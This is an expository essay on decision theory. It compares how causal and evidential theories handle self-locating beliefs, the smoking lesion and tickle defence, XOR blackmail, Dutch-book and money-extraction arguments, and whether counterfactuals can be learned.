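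Generalised Generalised Thirding does without a simulation model. If the agent's policy π moves a small step ε towards another policy π′, the dependant's policy moves too, and we can write

F(π + ε(π′ − π)) ≈ F(π) + ερ · (τ(π′) − F(π))

τ specifies which policy the dependant moves towards, and the weight ρ is how fast it moves. The agent's credence in being a dependant at some state is proportional to ρ times the expected number of visits to that state. If she is that dependant, she takes her act to have the effect that τ gives it. When every dependant is an exact copy, ρ can be 1 throughout, and the rule for her credences is again the self-indication assumption.

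In another version of the twins' problem, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, so that she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora's cooperation on each awakening has the square root of that probability. No fixed simulation model produces a square root, but Generalised Generalised Thirding applies. Always cooperating is the best policy, and it is stable with weights of 0.8 for Dorothea and 2 for Theodora. Dorothea is then 5/6 confident that she is Theodora. In that case her cooperating makes it 20 percentage points likelier that Theodora cooperates both times, so cooperating is ahead by

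5/6 × 3 × 0.2 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6

But weights of 1 and 1 are also permissible when she expects to cooperate. She is then only 2/3 confident that she is Theodora, her act has twice the effect if she is, and cooperating is ahead by

2/3 × 3 × 0.4 − 1/3 × 1.6 = 4/15

Multiplying each advantage by the total weight (4.8 in the first case and 3 in the second) gives 0.8 both times, which is also the rate at which her expected utility beforehand rises with p. Infinitely many sets of beliefs work, because a theorist can always raise the credence and lower the effect to match.

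### Are the beliefs made to fit?

Cooper and colleagues openly aim to find reasonable self-locating beliefs that bring CDT into line with the ex ante optimal policy. They say they want beliefs that "*justify* good policies", not just a way to find such policies. As a justification, they suggest that whether an agent identifies with something should perhaps depend only on how that thing functions or behaves. If the predictor's model of the agent will do whatever she does, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself, even if it is nothing like a conscious simulation.

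This approach has restrictions that limit tuning. Self-locating beliefs may not depend on the agent's utilities, so a theorist can't adjust the credences when a change in the payoffs makes another policy best. A *faithful* theory must give some credence to the agent being any exact copy that might exist, and treat the agent's act as making that copy's matching act more likely. A theory is *fanciful* if it gives credence to states that have no chance of occurring.

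No theory that is faithful and not fanciful always works. Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Good wine is worth 1 to her, poisoned wine −100 and abstaining 0, so the best policy is never to drink. But if she expects to follow that policy, she is sure the wine is good. If she is the real agent, she would gain by drinking it. If she is the predictor's model, nothing she does matters, because the real agent will abstain anyway. So she drinks, and the best policy isn't stable. The dependence function jumps here, since the slightest chance of drinking makes poisoning certain.

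Cooper and colleagues also consider a theorist who insists on recovering the best policy even when dependence functions jump. They prove that in some problems, every policy that mixes the two acts must be stable under her theory, even though some are better than others. By changing only the payoffs, we can make the same mixed policy optimal in a range of problems. Her beliefs can't change with the payoffs, so the only beliefs that suit the whole range are those on which the agent's act makes no difference. A theory flexible enough to give every verdict its author wants would therefore also allow bad verdicts. This conclusion is close to the boldest version of the tuning objection.

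Whether the milder complaint holds, that the theorist chose the beliefs for their verdicts, depends on how the predictor works. If it runs simulations that feel like the real thing, anyone should doubt that she is real, whatever she thinks of Newcomb's problem. The self-indication assumption also has independent support, such as the argument from the long-run frequency of awakenings. A two-boxer can accept all this and take one box when the predictor uses such simulations. But someone who is sure she is real, as Schwarz said he was about the $1 blackmail, has no reason to change her mind.

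Where nobody runs a simulation, the beliefs look chosen to give the wanted answer. Dorothea has no evidence that Theodora contains six copies of her, or that the chance of being Theodora is 5/6 rather than 2/3. She also has to want a short sentence for Dorothea even if she turns out to be Theodora, who in the story cares only about herself. And if the twins wear shoes of different colours, one would expect Dorothea to know which twin she is by looking at her own. Cooper and colleagues don't require her beliefs to respect such observations. One reason is that they want to leave open how the dependence works. Another is that the requirement could stop CDT from agreeing with the ex ante optimal policy, which is the motive the critic suspects.

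This approach also has a target that not every causal theorist shares, because it ranks policies by conditioning on them, as EDT does. If the predictor went by the agent's DNA at birth, a follower of CDT who could commit herself at any time after that would still commit to taking both boxes. To make her take one box, the theorist would have to give her some credence that she is whatever reads the DNA. The formal definition of a dependant doesn't even rule out the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, and an agent who refrained from smoking because she thought she might be a lesion would have stranger beliefs than most followers of EDT.

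EDT can also recover the ex ante optimal policy in the driver's problem, but with the halfer's beliefs. Caspar Oesterheld showed this using the *self-sampling assumption*, which divides the probability of each possible history equally among the agent's positions in it. In Wei Dai's variant, the driver conditions on a value of p, splits the probability of each route between the intersections on it, and multiplies by the payoff. The shares for each route add back up to its full probability, so the total is again 1 − p + 2p², and she always continues. She doesn't get stuck at exiting, because supposing a different p changes what she does at both intersections. Demski took the two results together to suggest that the correct self-locating beliefs depend on whether one prefers CDT or EDT. That would be odd, since these beliefs are supposed to be about where the driver is, and her position on the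 road doesn't depend on her theory of choice.

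## Conditioning instead of counterfactuals: evidential decision theory

Every proposal so far has needed something besides the agent's probabilities and utilities, such as a similarity ordering, a causal graph, an order of search or a count of simulated copies. EDT seems to need only the probabilities and utilities. They determine V(A) for any act A with positive probability, so nobody has to decide what "would" means.

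In the second section, centring did not constrain W(A), the part of the causal formula that represents what A would have brought in the cases where the agent does something else. EDT does not use W(A), so the agent's beliefs about W have no effect on her choice. The agent who took a prize worth 1 over a prize worth 3 because of those beliefs would therefore take the 3 under EDT.

According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a related attraction of EDT is that probabilistic independence has an exact definition when the probabilities are above zero, whereas many philosophers have found causal influence obscure. Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy. EDT's rule also sounds hard to reject. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern cites the philosopher David Papineau, who thinks the rule needs no further justification because everyone wants the results they desire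 to be probable.

### Causality as a pattern of correlations

The usual complaint against EDT is that good decisions depend on telling causes from correlations. Paul Christiano, who has written several defences of EDT, answers that its followers can do this as well as decisions require, because a causal graph implies statistical claims. If rain makes the path wet and a wet path makes people slip, then rain and slipping are correlated, but once we know whether the path is wet, learning whether it rained doesn't help us predict slipping. Christiano thinks relationships like these are the only part of causality that matters to decisions. On his view, we could still ask why the world contains them, but the answer wouldn't change what anyone should do.

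He then argues that EDT and CDT usually agree. Suppose the agent's beliefs fit a causal graph that includes her own decision, and she conditions on everything that feeds into the decision. Her act can be correlated with an outcome because it influences the outcome, or because something that influenced the act also influenced the outcome. By conditioning on the inputs, she blocks the second kind of connection. Only the act's own influence remains, so

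P(outcome | Act = a, Inputs = z) = P(outcome | do(Act = a), Inputs = z)

and she can behave like a causal theorist without having any concept of an intervention.

Statistics alone don't determine every causal arrow. A room's temperature and its thermometer's reading are correlated whichever we draw as the cause. But the agent also has beliefs about her own decisions. If she decides to warm the thermometer in her hand, she expects a higher reading and no change in the room. If she thought the reading controlled the temperature, she would expect the room to get warmer too.

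EDT takes into account correlations that come from a shared calculation, as with the calculators in Paris and Tokyo, while CDT ignores them. For someone who hasn't yet done the sum, the calculation plays the same statistical role as a common cause. An agent's decision is correlated in this way with her twin's decision and with a good predictor's prediction. Christiano sees no reason to give physical causes priority here, because he thinks people developed the concept of causality to make decisions.

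This is a good answer to the charge that EDT can't distinguish causes from correlations. But it assumes that the agent already has the right beliefs and knows the inputs to her own decision.

### What the agent conditions on

Suppose that in the smoking lesion problem half the population has the lesion. People with it smoke with probability 0.9 and people without it with probability 0.1. The lesion causes cancer in 80% of those who have it, and 10% of people without it also get cancer. Smoking has a utility of 10 and cancer a utility of −100.

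An agent who knows only this should be 90% confident that she has the lesion if she smokes, and 10% confident if she doesn't. Her probability of cancer is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 if she smokes and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17 if she doesn't.

V(smoke) = 10 − 73 = −63

V(abstain) = −17

So she abstains, although smoking does no harm. Now suppose the lesion always works by producing an urge to smoke, nobody without the lesion has this urge, and she knows whether she has it.

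| What she knows | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the statistics | −63 | −17 |
| She has the urge, and so the lesion | −70 | −80 |
| She lacks the urge, and so the lesion | 0 | −10 |

Once she knows whether she has the urge, she learns nothing more about the lesion from her act. The urge *screens off* the act from the lesion, so smoking is better by 10 whether or not she has the urge. Ellery Eells proposed this reply to the problem, which philosophers call the tickle defence. CDT doesn't need it, because a causal theorist who doesn't know whether she has the lesion puts the probability of cancer at 45% whether or not she smokes, and values smoking at −35 and abstaining at −45.

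EDT's advice therefore depends on whether the agent has noticed an urge. If the story specifies this, the theorist isn't tuning the verdict, since different evidence can justify different acts. But most versions don't specify it, and a theorist can add or remove the urge to get the verdict she wants. Without an urge, it is also unclear how the lesion leads people to smoke. If it interferes with their reasoning, they may not be following EDT.

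It is also doubtful that the statistics apply to an agent who follows EDT. If everyone followed EDT and knew only these figures, nobody would smoke, and smoking would no longer be a sign of the lesion. So the figures must come from people who decide in some other way. The agent needs a reason to think her own choice is evidence of the lesion as theirs was, and EDT doesn't provide one.

The tickle defence can also change EDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relied only on an inclination that the agent can now feel, her choice gives her no further evidence about box B, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. As Stern notes, philosophers now widely accept that the defence doesn't work in every case. The predictor may also have foreseen whether the agent would act on her inclination.

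A theorist can get two-boxing more directly by changing what counts as an option. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed that an agent should condition on *intervening* to take one box, rather than on taking it. An intervention has no causes among the other variables in the graph, so it provides no evidence about the prediction. The agent still maximises conditional expected utility, as EDT requires, but takes both boxes. Stern says that, on this view, the two sides share a decision rule but disagree about what makes a choice genuine.

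Someone who faces a predictor with a 99% record has little reason to think that her choice is an intervention. Two-boxers can answer that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, so she should decide as if her choice were an intervention. That answer needs a theory of agency, which the probability calculus doesn't provide.

Even an intervention can be bad news about something it doesn't affect. In Stern's Birthweight Problem, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Suppose the baby will be underweight only if she smokes or it has a dangerous genetic condition, which has a prior probability of 10%. If she smokes, her smoking accounts for the low weight, and the probability of the condition stays at 10%. If she doesn't, the baby must have the condition. EDT may therefore recommend smoking, even though she would find it mildly unpleasant and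 it can't remove the condition. The causal verdicts would be restored if every option had the same objective chance just before a genuine choice. Stern suggests this constraint but doesn't insist that we accept it.

### Acts with probability zero

The claim that EDT leaves nothing to tune applies only to acts with positive probability. *EDT vs CDT 2* (Christiano 2018) describes the problem of conditioning on the impossible as an important argument for CDT that Christiano had omitted from his earlier defence of EDT.

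One response, which the philosopher Alan Hájek has defended, is to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. V(A) can then have a value even when P(A) is zero, but the ratio no longer fixes that value. An agent who is certain to take the prize worth 1 can believe that, given that she takes the prize worth 3, she gets nothing. No observation will correct her, because she never takes it. Evidential theorists then have the same freedom that W(A) gave causal theorists, but only for acts the agent is sure she won't do.

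Another response is to suppose that the agent might do any act by accident, with a tiny probability ε, and then let ε shrink towards zero. Jessica Taylor has developed a version of EDT that uses such limits. The result can depend on the kind of accident. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem foresees deliberate choices perfectly, and the agent firmly intends to take both boxes but has a chance ε of taking only one by accident.

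| | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor doesn't foresee slips | 0 | 1,000 |
| The predictor foresees slips too | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

These values hold however small ε is, so the limit gives two-boxing in one case and one-boxing in the other. If slips aren't part of the story, the theorist has to invent them, and can get either answer by choosing which kind to invent.

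A similar problem arises when an act's probability is low but not zero. Suppose an agent has no wish to press a button, and the likeliest way for her to press it is by having a seizure. Pressing it is then evidence of a seizure, so V(press) is very low even if the button pays $10. She could avoid this by conditioning on how her brain is working, as in the tickle defence. But the more she knows about the causes of her act, the closer she comes to knowing which act she will perform, and the closer the probabilities of the other acts come to zero. So a follower of EDT needs enough self-knowledge to screen off misleading correlations, but not so much that she rules out her alternatives.

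### Choosing the probabilities

A theorist who can't tune counterfactuals could still tune the probability function P. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) observes that mathematically "conditional probabilities can be whatever you want them to be". For example, one could make EDT recommend smoking by stipulating that the probability of cancer given smoking equals the probability of cancer after an intervention to smoke. Vassend concludes that the dispute between EDT and CDT has no substance unless there are limits on how an agent may justify her conditional probabilities.

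Coherence is one limit on an agent's conditional probabilities. Vassend describes a student who thinks she has a 20% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't, but is 90% confident that she will pass. She is irrational however likely she thinks she is to study, because her overall probability of passing must be a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities.

Data provide another. Suppose one agent starts as if she had seen a treatment succeed in one of ten trials, and another as if she had seen it succeed in nine of ten. Both then watch 990 trials, of which 891 succeed. Their probabilities of success in the next trial are now 892/1,000 and 900/1,000, so their priors hardly matter. V(A) has this advantage over W(A) because it concerns only cases in which someone does A, and those are the cases an agent can observe.

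But the two agents have to regard the next trial as being like the earlier ones. Ilya Shpitser, who works on causal inference, challenged defenders of EDT to show how they would justify this with medical records. His example concerns HAART, a combination of drugs for HIV. Doctors give it mostly to patients who are already very ill, so patients who receive it die more often. Suppose a hospital has these records of 1,000 patients:

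| Patients' condition | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 450 | 180 (40%) | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Good | 50 | 2 (4%) | 450 | 45 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 182 (36.4%) | 500 | 75 (15%) |

The treatment helps both groups, but someone who looked only at the totals would withhold it.

Here she can condition on the patient's condition. Shpitser chose a harder case, in which this isn't enough. The first round of treatment is random. Doctors then measure each patient's vital signs and use them to decide who receives a second round. The patients' underlying health, which nobody records, affects both their vital signs and whether they die. If the analyst ignores the vital signs, the second treatment looks too dangerous, because it went to sicker patients. If she simply compares patients with the same vital signs, she hides some of the good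 that the first treatment did by improving them. The correct estimate for a first treatment a₀ and a second treatment a₁ is

Σ P(death | a₀, L, a₁) · P(L | a₀)

where the sum runs over the possible vital signs L. It contains only ordinary conditional probabilities. But to know that this is the right combination, the analyst needs to know what caused what.

Defenders of EDT replied that the relevant probability is that this patient dies given that *I* treat him, and that the frequencies in the records are only evidence about it. If half the records described hamsters, a sensible follower of EDT would ignore those. The defenders also proposed treating the two rounds as separate decisions. In the second round, the doctor has seen the vital signs, and since her decision depends on nothing else about the patient's health, conditioning on treatment gives the same answer as intervening.

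Shpitser objected that EDT's definition doesn't mention causes, so anyone who uses causal reasoning to find these probabilities is following CDT. That goes too far, because a scientist can use causal reasoning to find out whether a drug works without adopting any theory of choice, and a follower of EDT who reasons this way about drugs will still take one box in Newcomb's problem. But Shpitser is right that the difficult part of the decision comes before EDT's formula applies. There is "nothing left to choose" only once the agent has P, and in medicine most of the work is finding P.

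### When it is better to do nothing

Vassend argues that some causal reasoning can't be recovered by conditioning. Suppose your computer mostly works but sometimes freezes, and you know nothing about repairing computers. You should leave it alone. Vassend thinks you can infer this, without any exact probabilities, from the claims that leaving the computer alone won't change how likely it is to work and that tampering will make it less likely to work.

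To see why EDT has trouble with this, suppose a machine works exactly when a valve matches a hidden state. The state has two equally likely values, and the valve adjusts itself to match it 90% of the time. The machine therefore works with probability 0.9 if you leave the valve alone and go to the cinema, and 0.5 if you force the valve into one position.

The natural way to express the two claims in EDT is to compare each conditional probability with the overall probability that the machine works. Going to the cinema should leave that probability unchanged, and interfering should lower it. But the overall probability is an average of the conditional ones. If you are 80% likely to go to the cinema, it is

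0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

and going to the cinema raises it to 0.9. Vassend offers a general proof that the two claims contradict each other in EDT. In CDT they are compatible, because doing nothing simply leaves the original probabilities in place, while interfering replaces them.

The proof has a gap, because it requires interfering to have positive probability. If you are certain to leave the machine alone, the overall probability is 0.9, going to the cinema leaves it at 0.9, and interfering would still lower it to 0.5. Vassend can't object that the 0.5 is undefined, because he treats conditional probability as basic, as Hájek does. So the two claims are consistent, but together they imply that you are certain not to interfere, which is little help to someone who is still deciding.

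A follower of EDT who is still deciding can say instead that the machine is more likely to work if she leaves it alone than she thought overall. Vassend considers this reply and sees a drawback. If your computer has failed about once every three weeks, you would naturally be two-thirds confident that it will get through next week. On EDT, you can't adopt that as your overall confidence until you work out how likely you are to tamper with the computer.

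This drawback seems minor. The past record comes from a computer that nobody tampered with, so it supports a probability of two thirds *given* that you leave the computer alone. If there is a real chance that you will take a screwdriver to it, you should be less confident overall. EDT also gives the right advice in Vassend's example, since 0.9 is more than 0.5. His stronger point is that you need a reason to group going to the cinema with leaving the computer alone, and most people's reason would be that films don't affect computers. Christiano would describe that as another belief about correlations.

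### Conditioning is not updateless

A follower of EDT who sees a million in the transparent box takes both boxes, as the first section explained. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, many of the one-boxers agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also favoured one-boxing with transparent boxes, so few of the one-boxers were really followers of EDT.

It isn't enough for the agent to ignore what she has seen. Garrabrant (2017), in *Conditioning on Conditionals*, describes a problem for a follower of EDT who doesn't update on her observations but doesn't choose a policy either. She wants to condition on doing a certain act given those observations, but it isn't clear what that means. In counterfactual mugging, she might condition on the sentence "if Omega asks, I pay", read as it would be in elementary logic. The sentence is then true whenever the coin lands heads,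 because Omega doesn't ask in that case.

Suppose she thinks it 50% likely that she is someone who pays. Before the toss there are four equally likely cases:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| She is someone who pays | $10,000 | −$100 |
| She is someone who refuses | $0 | $0 |

Conditioning on "if Omega asks, I pay" rules out only the case where she refuses after tails, and the other three cases average $3,300. Conditioning on "if Omega asks, I refuse" rules out only the case where she pays after tails, and the other three average about $3,333. So she refuses, even though she has ignored the result of the toss. If she conditions on the whole policy instead, paying is worth $4,950 and refusing nothing.

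Christiano thinks followers of EDT have a special reason to stop updating. Someone offers you a bet on a mathematical statement that you consider 50% likely. You check it on a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, and the calculator shows "true". You win $1 if the statement is true and lose $1,000 if it is false. With 99% confidence you should refuse. But suppose the universe contains N copies of you, each with their own calculator, and you care about the total that they win. If the statement is true, 0.99N copies have seen "true" and will decide as you do. If it is false, only 0.01N have. With your updated probabilities, accepting is worth

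0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 0.01N × 1,000 ≈ 0.88N

and you accept. The calculator's answer has influenced the sum twice, through your confidence in the statement and through the number of copies who act with you. With the original probability of 50%, accepting is worth about −4.5N and you refuse. Christiano concludes that updating describes part of EDT's calculation and isn't something the agent should do beforehand.

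The same double counting can cost Sleeping Beauty money however the coin lands. On Sunday she accepts a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. Each time she wakes, she is offered another that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. A few cents added to each bet make it attractive. As a thirder, she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads, and as a follower of EDT, she expects to accept on both days if the coin landed tails. So she accepts, and loses about $5 overall either way.

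*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* disputes what follows from these cases. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, then under EDT she should rule out the second bet. If she can't, then on waking she thinks tails more likely, and it is unclear why a bet she made on Sunday should make her refuse one that now looks good. It would also be odd to choose beliefs to suit a theory of choice or one's concern for one's copies. If one doesn't care about one's copies, the calculator's answer counts only once. The double counting shows that updating and EDT combine badly in some bets, but not which of them to give up.

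Christiano also suggests that being updateless is partly a matter of caring about the people one might have turned out to be, which has little to do with belief. Suppose someone copies you, and pressing a button would cost copy A $1 and give copy B $2. Before either copy knows which one it is, both favour pressing the button. Once copy A sees the letter "A", it will press only if it cares about copy B. Such concern gives some agents a reason to follow the earlier policy, but an agent who cares only about herself as she now is can reject that reason.

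None of these reasons comes from conditioning on acts. CDT can also add policy selection, as the comparison of updateless theories in the section on policies showed. Christiano treats the two questions as independent.

### XOR blackmail

In the XOR blackmail problem, you hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether you would pay if you received a letter demanding $1,000. She sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and you will pay, or it has termites and you won't. (In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two".) You receive the letter.

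Given that you pay, the house is sound and you lose $1,000. Given that you refuse, it has termites and you lose $1,000,000. So under EDT you pay. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites, so under CDT the probability of termites is the same whichever act you suppose. All paying does is lose you $1,000, so you refuse.

Suppose the rumour had a 1% chance of being true before the letter came. The policy of paying then has an expected cost of

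0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990

and the policy of refusing has an expected cost of $10,000. Someone who pays has termites as often as someone who refuses, and also loses $1,000 whenever her house is sound. A follower of EDT who chooses a policy before any letter arrives therefore refuses, but a follower of CDT refuses without needing to choose policies at all.

Defenders of EDT often point out that one-boxers end up richer. Among people who receive the letter, payers also end up $999,000 richer than refusers, but only because the predictor writes to payers with sound houses and to refusers with termites. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions, and uses a new case to turn the argument from wealth against EDT.

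The tickle defence doesn't help much. If you are sure beforehand that you will pay, you can infer from the letter's arrival that the house is sound, and you would like to keep your $1,000. But refusing then has probability zero, and its value depends on how you imagine the refusal happening. If it is a slip that the predictor missed, the house is still sound and refusing is better. If the predictor foresaw it, the house has termites. If you aren't sure what you will do, this argument for refusing is unavailable. Both acts then have positive probability, the description of the case determines the conditional probabilities, and EDT recommends paying.

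## Counterfactuals constrained by betting and learning

Probability theory lets two people assign different probabilities to rain, but it still constrains what each of them can believe. Each person's probabilities must fit together, so that her probabilities for rain and for no rain add up to 1, and the rest depends on her evidence and judgment. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes treating counterfactuals the same way. He thinks theorists have been wrong to look for the one correct procedure for working out what would happen, and should instead assume that many counterfactual beliefs are permissible and look for the few constraints that any rational set of them must meet. This would be the strongest reply to the tuning objection, because theorists could reject a counterfactual for reasons that don't depend on which act it favours.

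### The permissive theory

Demski begins with the weakest theory of this kind, the permissive one from the second section, whose main axiom is centring. In this theory, "if B were so, A would be so" is basic rather than defined by similar worlds, graphs or proofs. A theorist may add other axioms, provided they are weak enough that a rational agent can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent chooses whichever act looks counterfactually best.

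That rule also governs how the agent learns. Designers often make learning programs try random acts occasionally, but such a program would eventually press a button that destroyed the world. The permissive agent experiments only when it expects the information to be worth more than what it loses by experimenting. Demski hopes someone can prove that such an agent learns the consequences of its acts, at least if it knows that none of them is catastrophic.

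Sam Eisenstat, who worked on these problems with Demski, favoured something like the permissive theory until Demski's Dutch book argument persuaded him to give it up.

### Buying high and selling low

The bookmaker needs an act A that the agent might do, where U(A), what she thinks A would bring, differs from V(A), what she expects given that she does A. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is perfect and the agent thinks she is 50% likely to take one box. Then V(one box) is $1,000,000, and on the causal reading U(one box) is $500,000.

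1. Before she chooses, the bookmaker offers her a contract for $2. If she takes only box B, he will pay her a thousandth of the amount by which her winnings exceed $500,000, and she will pay him a thousandth of any shortfall. If she takes both boxes, the contract is void.
2. She values the contract by her probabilities, as she would any other bet. There is a 50% chance that she takes one box, in which case she wins a million and the contract pays $500. It is worth $250 to her, so she buys it.
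3. While she is choosing, he offers to buy it back for $1. She now asks what would happen if she did each act. If she took one box, she would win $500,000 on average, so on average the contract would pay nothing. If she took both, it would be void. Either way she would rather have the $1.
4. She is $1 poorer whichever act she does.

The same method works against any counterfactuals, including logical ones, and if U(A) is the higher of the two the bookmaker reverses the contract. Scaled up to full size, the contract is initially worth P(A) times the gap between U(A) and V(A). By the decomposition in the second section, this equals

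P(A) · (1 − P(A)) · |W(A) − V(A)|

The loss is zero if she is certain to do A or certain not to. As Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* points out, the loss is proportional to the act's probability, so a gap between the two expectations becomes easier to defend as the act becomes less likely. But unlikely acts also leave the most room for tuning.

A causal theorist can object that an agent who follows CDT knows she will take both boxes, so the bookmaker has nothing to sell her. Demski answers that CDT is supposed to advise people who aren't certain to follow it, and that real agents seldom know exactly what they will do. But it matters why they don't know. Suppose the agent has firmly decided to take both boxes and is uncertain only because her hand might slip. She sells the contract back as part of the act she intends. If her hand slips, she never makes the sale, so she still holds the contract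 in the one case where it pays.

Foresight causes a more serious problem. If she knows at step 1 that she will sell the contract for $1, she won't pay $2 for it. The bookmaker therefore has to keep the second offer secret, and a scheme that works only on someone who doesn't know the rules is weak evidence that she is irrational.

Demski had doubts too. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), he wrote that a causal agent could be led to bet against her own counterfactual expectations, but that this was merely peculiar and not really a Dutch book. He later added a note that a Dutch book was possible after all. *Dutch-Booking CDT* still asks how much weight such arguments deserve, given that followers of EDT also depart from their own earlier plans.

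### Two boxes for sale

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, found a case in which the agent loses even though he knows all the rules. A seller offers the agent two boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday she predicted his choice and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both believe that her prediction is 75% likely to be right, and he has no source of randomness that she can't foresee.

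Whichever box he buys is only 25% likely to contain the $3, so on average he pays $1 for 75 cents. Under EDT he walks away. Under CDT he considers what is already in the boxes. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy nothing, box 1 or box 2. Then

P(box 1 is full) = p₀ + p₂

P(box 2 is full) = p₀ + p₁

These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is at least 50% likely to be full. Buying that box has a causal expected value of at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50. So he buys it and loses 25 cents on average. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that he probably bought an empty box.

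To make the loss certain, Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer, who on Monday treats his Tuesday purchase like any other future event, expects to lose 25 cents on it. So he pays the 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Foresight doesn't protect him, because it is his reason for paying. A buyer who followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

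### What the causal theorist can answer

The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, which matters because a causal theorist might object that nobody can predict a careful follower of CDT. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she expects him to leave. He will think that one of the boxes is worth at least $1.05, but the one he buys will contain 0.45 × 2.10 = $0.945 on average. Most people are somewhat predictable even at rock-paper-scissors. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. Giving the buyer a coin needn't help him, because the seller can arrange to empty both boxes if she sees him toss it. Tossing would then cause him a loss, so under CDT he doesn't toss, and he faces the original problem.

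The theorist could instead accept the conflict between Monday and Tuesday, since a follower of EDT also changes her mind about the transparent boxes. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that she sees the money before she changes her mind. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer changes his mind only because the purchase has become his present choice, which is a poor reason to pay 20 cents for nothing.

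Schwarz has a more promising reply. In his blog post *Dicing with death*, he complains that almost every apparent counterexample to CDT neglects how an agent's beliefs about her own act change as she deliberates. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, he applies this to a case of Ahmed's. Pressing a button costs the agent $1 if a reliable predictor expected her to press it and wins her $1 if not. Afterwards she may bet that the prediction was right, which wins 50 cents if it was and loses $1.50 if it wasn't. If she presses and then bets, she loses 50 cents whatever the prediction was. Ahmed argues that CDT recommends pressing and then betting to someone who starts out thinking that the predictor expected her to press.

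Schwarz answers that the agent shouldn't still hold this belief after deliberating. If she settles on not pressing, she becomes confident that the predictor foresaw it, and she can expect to win 50 cents on the bet. That decision is stable. Being evenly undecided is also stable, with an expected value of zero, and pressing may be stable too, with an expected loss of 50 cents. Schwarz's preferred version of CDT requires her to end up in the best stable state, so she doesn't press.

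The man buying boxes has no such decision to settle on. If he expects to buy box 1, box 2 looks better to him, and vice versa. If he expects to buy neither, he thinks both are probably full. He is stable only while evenly undecided between the two boxes. Buying is then a good deal if the seller can't predict which box he will pick, but he loses money if she can. So the case still counts against CDT for a buyer who is predictable even when undecided, such as a computer program whose code the seller has read.

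It doesn't follow that such a buyer must adopt EDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a causal theorist who considers several probability distributions at once and judges each option by the one least favourable to it. He buys neither box, since each is probably empty on one of his distributions. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is worth $1,000 more on every distribution. The sale therefore refutes orthodox CDT without showing that U(A) must equal V(A). Even if the two must agree, V(A) might be what has to change. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that an adequate model of deliberation can bring EDT into line with CDT in Newcomb's problem.

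### A hypothesis that experience never refutes

Demski's 2018 post gives an argument from learning that doesn't need a bookmaker. It proposes that nobody should be able to correct an agent's counterfactuals systematically. Suppose an agent calls heads or tails against an opponent who sees her call before playing. She always wins nothing, though the other call would have won 1. Under CDT she comes to expect ½ from each call, however often she loses, so she would keep playing even if she could have ¼ for sitting out. Her beliefs satisfy centring, since each time she agrees that the call she made won nothing, and only the pattern over many games shows that something is wrong.

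Demski uses a repeated Newcomb problem to test whether the permissive theory lets an agent learn from such a pattern. The small box holds $1, and the big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent considers two hypotheses, one causal and one logical, which correspond to the causal and prediction-tracking readings in the second section.

| Probability of taking one box | Causal: one box | Causal: both | Logical: one box | Logical: both |
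|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1 | $10 | $1 |
| ½ | $5 | $6 | $10 | $1 |
| 1 | $10 | $11 | $10 | $1 |

If the agent is sure what she will do, the hypotheses agree about the outcome of that act and differ only about the outcome of the other. An agent who mostly believes the causal hypothesis takes both boxes and gets $1. Both hypotheses predicted this, so she learns nothing about which is true.

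The rounds in which she is undecided look more informative, because the logical hypothesis then predicts the actual payoff correctly and the causal one doesn't. Demski models her beliefs as prices in a betting market, where a hypothesis gains influence when bets based on it make money. Suppose a trader who believes the logical hypothesis buys a claim to the one-box payoff for $5 and sells a claim to the two-box payoff for $6. If she takes one box and gets $10, the trader gains $5 on the first claim. But she now knows that the big box was full, and prices still follow the causal hypothesis, so the two-box claim rises to $11 and he loses $5 on it. If she takes both boxes, he again gains $5 on the claim about the act she chose and loses $5 on the other. Either way he only breaks even, despite predicting the actual payoff correctly.

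Demski leaves open whether a cleverer trading strategy would profit, but he suspects that the causal hypothesis can keep its influence indefinitely. The objection that counterfactuals are untestable is strongest here, because the agent can repeat the experiment as often as she likes without getting evidence about the act she didn't do.

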